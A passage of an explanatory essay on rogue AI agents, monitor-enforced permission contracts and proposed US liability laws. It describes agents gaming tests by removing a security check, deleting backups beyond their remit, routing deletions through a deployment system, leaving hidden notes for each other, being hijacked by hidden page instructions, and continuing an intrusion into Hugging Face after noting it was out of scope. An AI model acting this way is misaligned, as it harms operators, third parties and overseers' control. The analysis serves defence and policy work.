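Limiting the agent to the four actions its task needs wouldn't make it safe, because permission to write to the billing repository covers anything the agent might write. It could finish the update but remove a check that stops customers from seeing each other's invoices, just to get a failing test to pass. It could also copy a password from a library into the billing code, where more people can read it.

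A harmful write can also affect systems outside the repository. Many companies have a deployment system that automatically runs new code. If that system can delete backups, the agent could get around its own limits, without breaking any of them, by writing a script that deletes the backups when the deployment system runs it. The deployment system would then be the confused deputy.

The company has to inspect the content of each update, because nobody could list every possible update as a separate action. It can have a person or a different model review each update before deployment, run tests that the agent can't edit, and give the deployment system narrow permissions of its own.

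Asking a human to approve every step is a poor substitute. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Criminals already exploit this habit by flooding someone's phone with login prompts until the person accepts one. NIST points to approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy. The engineer would approve a plan for the whole update once, and the agent would ask again only if it needed to depart from the plan.

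### Turning an engagement letter into checks

Written limits are more useful if a machine can enforce them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows how to write enforceable limits for agents that security firms hire out to attack their clients' systems. An agent that refused every attack would be useless for this work, so the limits have to distinguish the client's systems from everybody else's.

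The paper's example starts with an engagement letter. The agent may test all subdomains of example.com with up to 10,000 GET and HEAD web requests, which ask for information without submitting any. It may not access local files or start other programs, and it may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

The letter looks clear, but a computer needs answers to questions it leaves open. A subdomain may lead to a server that belongs to another company, for instance, or a page may redirect the agent to a different site. Once the operator has settled these points, the letter becomes a contract in the form of rules. A program called a monitor sits between the agent and the outside world and examines each effect the agent tries to have, such as a web request or a change to a file. It lets an effect through only if all five of these conditions hold:

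- *Scope.* The target is on the list.
- *Allowed.* The contract permits this type of effect.
- *Not forbidden.* No prohibition applies. A prohibition overrides a permission.
- *Budget.* The effect wouldn't take the total over the limit.
- *Disclosure.* Any data it declares is going to an approved destination.

For the budget, the monitor adds the cost of the new effect, $e$, to the cost of everything it has already let through:

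$$\text{cost}(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{cost}(e_j) \le B.$$

With a limit of $B = 10{,}000$ requests, the monitor allows one more after 9,999 and denies the next.

In the paper's example, the agent requests a page at api.example.com, which the monitor allows. The server replies with a redirect to admin.example-corp.com, a different domain, and the monitor stops the agent from following it. The monitor also blocks a POST request, which would submit data. Later, a hidden instruction on a page causes the agent to try to send its findings to an outsider's site. The monitor blocks this because the destination is out of scope, without having to detect that the agent has been hijacked.

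David and colleagues prove that the effects allowed through satisfy the contract, whatever sequence of effects an agent attempts. The proof starts with an empty record of allowed effects, which satisfies the contract, and then adds one attempt at a time. If the record satisfies the contract so far, it still does after the next attempt, because a denied effect leaves the record unchanged and an allowed effect has passed all five checks. They verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if the model is hijacked or deliberately disobedient.

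The theorem comes close to being true by construction, so its value in practice depends on the assumptions:

- Every relevant effect passes through the monitor before it happens.
- The monitor receives an accurate description of each effect, including any data it discloses.
- Nobody has tampered with the monitor.

These conditions are hard to satisfy. Encryption hides the type of a web request from a monitor placed too low in the system, so the operator has to intercept the request before the computer encrypts it. A tool that reaches the network by another route voids the guarantee. The paper doesn't test whether a real deployment could meet the conditions.

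The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of a permitted effect, the timing of messages or the agent's intent. A contract that allowed only downloads would have blocked the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in Artifactory, but one that also allowed uploads would have let them through, since a note and a package are both uploads. For the maintenance agent, a contract could forbid deleting backups and cap how much storage an update uses, but it couldn't distinguish a good update from a bad one.

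Operators can combine contracts, which helps when a security team sets company-wide rules and an engineer sets rules for one task. The combined contract permits only what both permit, forbids whatever either forbids and takes the lower of the two budgets. Any conduct that satisfies it also satisfies both originals, as long as the two measure costs and track data in the same way. The security team therefore needs to forbid backup deletions only once, and no engineer can permit them by accident.

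### An entry in the threat register

A threat register lists the threats an organisation plans for and the controls against each one. A definition from US agencies now supports including an agent in that list. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a super intelligence (SI) control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls, without being told to by the operator or an adversary. The paper uses "super intelligence" where NIST's earlier papers used "AI". According to a note in the paper, an SI system is "the source of a control incident", whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or information is the target.

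The definition fits case 1 better than most older definitions do because it includes implicit policies. Nobody had told the maintenance agent to leave other teams' backups alone, but the engineer's request implied it. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

The middle column below shows what an entry for the maintenance agent might look like. The right column shows how the company might record the same loss as a software failure. The test results are invented.

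| | Agent as threat actor | Software failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The maintenance agent, choosing its own methods, with no outsider involved | A fault in the storage or clean-up software |
| Assets | Backups, billing code, shared libraries, deployment credentials | Backups |
| Likely trigger | Full storage, a deadline or a refused request | A worn-out disk, a wrong date or full storage |
| Assumed abilities | Uses any permission it has; looks for another route after a refusal; finds stray credentials and wrong settings; acts faster than staff; may give a false report | Doesn't react to controls |
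| Controls | Six permissions; backups under an account it can't use; independent review of updates; separate logs; automatic suspension after repeated refusals | A second copy of each backup; an alert when storage reaches 80% |
| Evidence that they work | The system refused a test deletion from the agent's account; no deletion in 300 trial runs with full storage; on-call staff cut off access in four minutes during a drill | Staff restored a backup last month; disk failure rates for three years |
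| Who can revoke access | The agent's owner and the on-call engineer | Not applicable |
| Review when | The model, its tools or its permissions change | The company replaces hardware or software |

The abilities that the agent is assumed to have make the most difference. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company that plans for this will put its second copy of the backups under a different account, while one that plans only for a fault may leave both copies under the same account. Testing backup restores is useful in either case, and a company can reasonably keep both entries because disks still fail.

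The evidence row needs care because some controls are easier to test than others. If the agent has no permission to delete backups, one attempt from its account shows whether the system blocks the deletion, and staff need to repeat the test only when the settings change. It is harder to test whether the agent will find a way round that control, because its behaviour varies from run to run. If the true chance of a deletion per run is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. So 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but an agent that met a full disk 1,000 times a year could still delete backups about ten times a year. The trial is also weak evidence if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

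The agencies also recommend recording near misses, practicing incident response and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Hugging Face might have identified its intruders sooner if it had known whom to ask.

### What written limits change in law

Written limits help most in a civil claim. If the contract with the agent's supplier bars the agent from deleting backups without approval, the company can prove a breach without arguing about what "maintenance" normally includes. In a negligence claim, the register and the test results can show that the company took reasonable care. But if the company listed its agent as a threat to the backups and then did nothing, the same records can hurt it, because it can hardly argue that the loss was unforeseeable.

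The documents matter less in a US criminal case. Under the gates-up-or-down test, a written rule might not make access unauthorised if the computer's settings permit it. Cutting the agent's permissions from 120 to six is therefore likely to have more legal effect than a policy telling it to use only six. Written limits matter more in Britain, where an employee can commit the access offence by knowingly exceeding limits the employer has clearly defined. In both countries, a written rule can help to prove what an engineer knew, but it can't make the agent's own decision count as anyone's intent.

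An operator also can't authorize access to someone else's system. A client can agree to a test of its own servers, but if one of its subdomains leads to another company's machines, the client's consent doesn't cover them. If the operator put those machines in scope by mistake, the monitor would let the agent attack them, because every action would satisfy the contract. Before adding an address to the list, the operator has to find out who owns the machine behind it and get that owner's consent.

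## Choosing how to change the law

An operator can tighten its own permissions, but only a legislature can change who is liable when an agent breaks into somebody else's system. In October 2026, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that existing law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, also reports that the White House thinks existing liability law works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

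Weil's warning applies to the CFAA, which requires a person who intended the access. It is too broad for civil law, because a victim can still sue a careless company for negligence, although victims with no prior relationship to the company often can't recover purely financial losses.

Legislators who want to go further have five main options. They can put duties on the agent itself, judge its conduct as if a human had done it, punish the people behind it, make developers pay for harm regardless of fault, or require safeguards and a way to stop the agent. The maintenance agent's deleted backups (case 1) and the Hugging Face intrusion (case 3) are good tests of these options because they differ in authorization. The maintenance agent used only permissions it had been given, while OpenAI's agents had no right to be in Hugging Face's systems.

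### Giving the agent duties but no rights

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that the law treat an AI agent as an actor with duties but without the rights of a legal person. A court could then find that an agent had broken the CFAA, but Congress would first have to amend the Act because the *Perplexity* panel held that "whoever" means a person.

Nobody can fine or jail an agent, so a finding that an agent broke the law would need consequences for people. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A legislature could bar public bodies from using a model that fails tests of whether it refuses, or make the developer financially liable when the model breaks the law.

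An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever runs them and have no built-in legal limits. A soldier ordered to assassinate a political rival has a legal duty to refuse and may fear prison, but an AI agent has neither that duty nor any fear of punishment.

In case 3, a court could find that OpenAI's agents broke the law, since they got past logins and at least some of them had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds. In case 1, a court might find that the maintenance agent committed the CFAA's damage offence, because it deleted the backups on purpose and nobody had decided to allow that. This design can therefore cover harm that an agent does within its granted permissions, but only where a human with the same access would also have broken the law.

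Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies legal actors in Spanish law that lack full personhood. Spain can, for example, tax a dead person's estate before the heirs have accepted it. But an AI agent, unlike an estate, has no assets to pay with.

The technical side of the proposal is harder. The agents that cause the most trouble already ignore instructions, and OpenAI's agents carried on after noting that they were out of scope. They might have ignored a legal duty too, but such a duty would still give developers something definite to train for and regulators something to test.

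Developers might also try to avoid liability by blaming the agent. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would instead hold developers accountable under state product liability law. The two approaches are compatible if the statute provides that an agent's breach never reduces its developer's liability. California's AB 316 already stops defendants from blaming the AI in civil cases.

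### Judging the agent as if it were human

LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses a simpler "fictive approach" in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* Under this approach, an agent's action violates a law only if a human who took the same action would have violated it. The agent has no duties of its own, and the comparison with a human determines whether a developer or operator faces consequences. SB 53 already uses this kind of comparison for some catastrophic risks.

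Case 3 is easy under this approach because a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have broken the CFAA. In case 1, probably only the damage offence could apply, as with the employee discussed earlier. Whether it did would depend on whether the imagined human believed they were allowed to delete old backups.

This approach is attractive because legislators don't have to write a new criminal code for software. Existing limits also carry over, so an agent that only broke its operator's computer policy would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, just as the police sergeant in *Van Buren* did not.

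LawAI prefers actual duties, mainly because agents may think and act very differently from people. A judge who compared the Hugging Face attackers with humans would have to imagine either 700 hackers exchanging tens of thousands of messages or a single hacker working impossibly fast. LawAI also points out that comparing agents with humans fails for laws that apply only to AI. If a statute required agents to identify themselves to websites, no human could violate it, so under this comparison no agent could either.

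### What an agent intends

Both designs need a way to decide what an agent intended or knew. The imagined human in the fictive approach has no beliefs, so the court has to supply them. The court could ask what a reasonable person would have believed, but that would turn a crime of intent into one of carelessness. It could instead use the agent's transcripts and replays, but then it would be attributing a mental state to the model after all.

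If agents have duties of their own, the legislature can write a definition of intent for them. It could use the test described earlier, under which an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed, another action would have served the agent equally well. If the space had been guaranteed to be cleared another way, the maintenance agent would have had no reason to delete anything, so under this test it intended to free the space.

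It is less clear whether the agent intended to destroy the backups. It would have deleted them even if they had already been corrupted beyond use but still filled the disk, so by this test the loss of usable backups was only a side effect. A criminal court would be unlikely to accept that argument from an employee, because deleting data normally means destroying it. A statute would therefore need to state that an agent intends the immediate and obvious results of its commands.

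In AISI's replays, the text Mythos 5 wrote while attacking often contradicted its answers to direct questions about the harm. A legislature would also have to decide which of these counts as the model's knowledge.

It would also have to decide whether copies of a model are one actor or many. LawAI raises this question but doesn't settle it. If the 700 agents were one actor, a single agent's statement that Hugging Face was out of bounds would count against all of them, but they couldn't be guilty of conspiracy, which requires at least two actors. If they were separate actors, a court could find a conspiracy, but it would need evidence of what each agent knew.

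### Making people liable for their agents' hacking

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy avoid these questions by looking at people's conduct. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on October 1, 2026, would amend the CFAA. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes three main provisions:

- *Operators* would face criminal and civil liability if they know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
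- *Developers* would face both kinds of liability if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and know, or should know, that their agent is capable of it.
- *Prosecutors*, both federal and state, could charge operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the CFAA's hacking offences.

Accounts differ on what state of mind would make an operator liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the standard as liability for reckless deployment, which would require only that the operator consciously ignored a serious risk. After the June alert, a prosecutor could probably make a reasonable case that OpenAI was reckless. If the operator instead has to know that damage will follow, OpenAI could reply that it expected its containment to work.

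The developer's standard is easier to apply to case 3. OpenAI was running the test to measure how well its models could hack, so it knew they might be able to. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The same is likely true of most developers, because a model that is good at programming tends to be good at finding flaws in programs.

Case 1 mostly falls outside the bill, which is about hacking. The maintenance agent did not bypass any barrier, and the company lost only its own backups. A client whose files were in those backups might argue that deleting them was hacking damage, but would first have to show that the deletion was unauthorised.

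The bill's main advantage is that it puts pressure on people who can respond to it. Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage, a threat that would not deter an AI agent. But "should know" is a negligence standard, which requires little fault for an offence punishable by prison. Legislators could keep that standard for civil claims and require recklessness for criminal charges.

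When developers release a model's weights for anyone to download, users can strip out the safeguards, as the Taiwanese report notes. A court would then also have to decide whether safeguards that are easy to remove were reasonable.

### The September hearing

Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue agents the day before he and Murphy announced the bill. He compared an agent to any other product. If a company makes an agent recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

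Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that existing civil law could help a good deal. Roll Call reports that he pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested an addition to the CFAA that would let consumers sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the Act, but they have to show that a person broke it.

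Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to test models during development with the same access as employees, and developers to preserve their agents' written reasoning. This would help under any of the liability designs, because a claimant who can't see what an agent did will struggle to prove anything about it.

Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. President Trump had met AI executives the day before and announced a safety commitment he called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, replied in effect that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough.

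### Should computer crime law mention AI?

Johnson reports Leonard Bailey's objection that computer crime laws should be technology-neutral, and there is a good argument for it. A burglary statute doesn't need a separate rule for crowbars, and the CFAA has covered worms and stolen passwords without naming either. An offence limited to AI agents would need a definition of one, and defendants would argue that their software didn't meet it.

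The bill would also treat similar carelessness differently depending on whether AI was involved. Suppose a student tests a worm that contains no AI on a closed network, and it escapes. The bill would not punish the student, but the developer of an equally destructive AI agent could go to prison.

Congress could meet this objection by punishing anyone who recklessly releases, or fails to contain, software that breaks into computers. This would cover both the worm and the agent. But it would also alarm people who publish tools for testing security, so the law would need an exception for legitimate research. OpenAI would probably try to use that exception.

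A law that treats all tools alike also doesn't settle who should be responsible when an AI system breaks into a computer without any human intending it. The CFAA can omit rules for specific tools because ordinary tools don't break in unless a person uses them.

### Making developers pay without proof of fault

Strict liability removes the need to prove intent or carelessness. The Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm that the models cause, by classing the activity as ultra-hazardous. Courts already treat blasting with explosives this way.

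The difficulty of proving negligence is a large part of the case for the bill. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't show negligence when the choices about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few laboratories. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or repair the underlying model.

The usual objection to strict liability is that AI is useful. Under a traditional American test, courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider, among other factors, whether its danger outweighs its value to the community. This is partly why Ryan Calo expects them to hold back from imposing strict liability. A statute avoids that problem because the legislature does the weighing itself. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) also warned that two earlier bills would set back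 American AI and the economy. One of those bills required proof that a developer had failed to take reasonable care, so this objection would apply with more force to strict liability.

The reply is that builders still use explosives. Strict liability doesn't ban an activity; it makes the activity pay for its accidents. Suppose a company has taken every reasonable precaution, and a test still has a 0.1% chance of causing strangers a $20 million loss. The expected loss is

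$$0.001 \times \$20{,}000{,}000 = \$20{,}000.$$

Under negligence law, the careful company pays none of this, so it will run even a test worth only $15,000 to it. Under strict liability, it will cancel that test but still run one worth $50,000. Strict liability therefore discourages only tests that cost more than they are worth.

That reasoning fails when most of the benefit goes to other people. A safety test might be worth $10,000 to the company and $100,000 to the public, which learns what the model can do. The company would cancel the test rather than accept an expected bill of $20,000, and society as a whole would be worse off. This matters for incidents like the July intrusion, which grew out of a test of dangerous capabilities. A legislature could respond by subsidising such tests or capping the developer's liability when it follows approved containment rules.

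Limiting the rule to catastrophic harm also protects ordinary uses of AI, but the model bill would then not cover either test case. Deleted backups aren't a catastrophe, and nothing known about Hugging Face's losses suggests one. Even in a catastrophe, the rule could be weaker than it looks, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Tsalidis himself argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could cover.

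Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is wider. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Nicholas Wu (2026) says it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help Hugging Face. In case 1, a client with lost files looks more like a third party than the company that chose to run the agent. At the hearing, Ohm proposed a narrower rule that would impose strict liability only for serious physical injury or death.

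Some proposals would limit liability instead. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, which it called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

### Requiring safeguards and an off switch

The remaining bills try to prevent damage rather than assign liability after it happens. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct NIST to write standards and best practices for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would build on work NIST has already begun.

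Such standards suit case 1 better than any of the liability rules. A requirement to keep backups where the maintenance agent can't delete them works whether or not the deletion counts as an attack. However, NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, so its force would come largely from contracts and from courts that treat it as evidence of reasonable care. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, includes praise from Infoblox and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products.

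The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in late July, is much more forceful. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists the triggers:

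- a model tries to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown;
- an incident kills at least 10 people;
- an incident causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- some other loss of control occurs.

Hiru News reports that the bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. This definition doesn't depend on permissions, so it could cover an agent that stayed within them. But it depends on the developer's intent, while the permission-intent gap depends on the operator's. If the developer had designed the maintenance agent to clear old backups from a full disk, the deletion wouldn't be a loss of control, even though the company never wanted it. Even if the deletion did qualify, the government would be unlikely to shut down a model over one company's backups.

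Case 3 fits the definition, but a shutdown order would have come too late, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. The bill's reporting duties might have helped more. If OpenAI had promptly reported the June break-in on its own systems, officials would have had up to two weeks to ask whether its containment was good enough. An off switch also can't stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and shutting down a widely used model would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

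Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses a different problem, which is how a website can know that an agent is acting for a real customer. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a framework in which a person designates a "custodial user agent". According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the agent would have to act in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that it has valid authorisation, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents.

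This would help most in case 4, where Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself and Perplexity declined. A designated agent would have to show whom it was working for, so the parties could then argue about whether the site must accept the customer's choice. The duty to act in a user's best interest could also cover some harm that an agent does within its granted permissions, such as deleting Emily's email when she asked only for suggestions. The change would help less in the maintenance case, which involves a company's internal agent, and hardly at all in case 3, where OpenAI's agents had no user whose authorisation they could show.

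### Where the proposals stand

As of early December 2026, no federal proposal described here was reported to have become law or received a floor vote. The AI Kill Switch Act had been introduced, and Lieu was still pressing for passage within the year in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. Graham describes the AI Agent Accountability Act as introduced, while LaCasse writes that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. The AI AGENT Act was a discussion draft when DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) appeared in July, and no introduction has been reported since. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

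A legislature can combine designs. Case 1 gives the weakest reason for a new crime, because the company suffers most of the loss and can prevent it with tighter permissions and a better contract. A broad offence could also revive the fear behind *Van Buren*, that breaking an office policy would become a federal crime. The argument for new law is stronger when strangers bear the loss. In those cases, combining liability for unreasonable containment with a duty to report early escapes would cover more of what went wrong in July than either measure alone.

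| Design | Leading proposal and status, December 2026 | Does it reach harm wholly within granted permissions (case 1)? | Does it reach the Hugging Face intrusion (case 3)? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for the agent | Law-Following AI; academic proposal | Sometimes, if a human would also have broken the law | Yes, though people must still bear the consequences | Agents may ignore the duty |
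| Judge the agent as a human | Fictive approach; SB 53 uses a similar comparison | Sometimes, on the same condition | Yes | The court has to supply the imagined human's state of mind |
| Liability for people behind the agent | AI Agent Accountability Act; announced, no reported vote | Mostly no | Probably, if safeguards were unreasonable | Singles out one technology; "should know" is a low bar for a crime |
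| Strict liability | ARCH Act; model state bill | No, unless the harm is catastrophic | No, for the same reason | May discourage tests that benefit the public |
| Strict liability, wider version | CLAIM Act; draft | Possibly, for a third party such as a client | Probably | Same, across more kinds of harm |
| Security standards | Stop Rogue AI Act; introduced, no reported vote | Yes, by preventing it | Yes, if developers follow them | Standards may be voluntary |
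| Power to stop a model | AI Kill Switch Act; introduced, no reported vote | In principle, but an order is unlikely | Yes, but an order would have come too late | Officials have to learn of the incident in time |
| Proof of a user's authorisation | AI AGENT Act; discussion draft | Partly, through the duty to the user | Hardly at all | Covers agents that work for a user |
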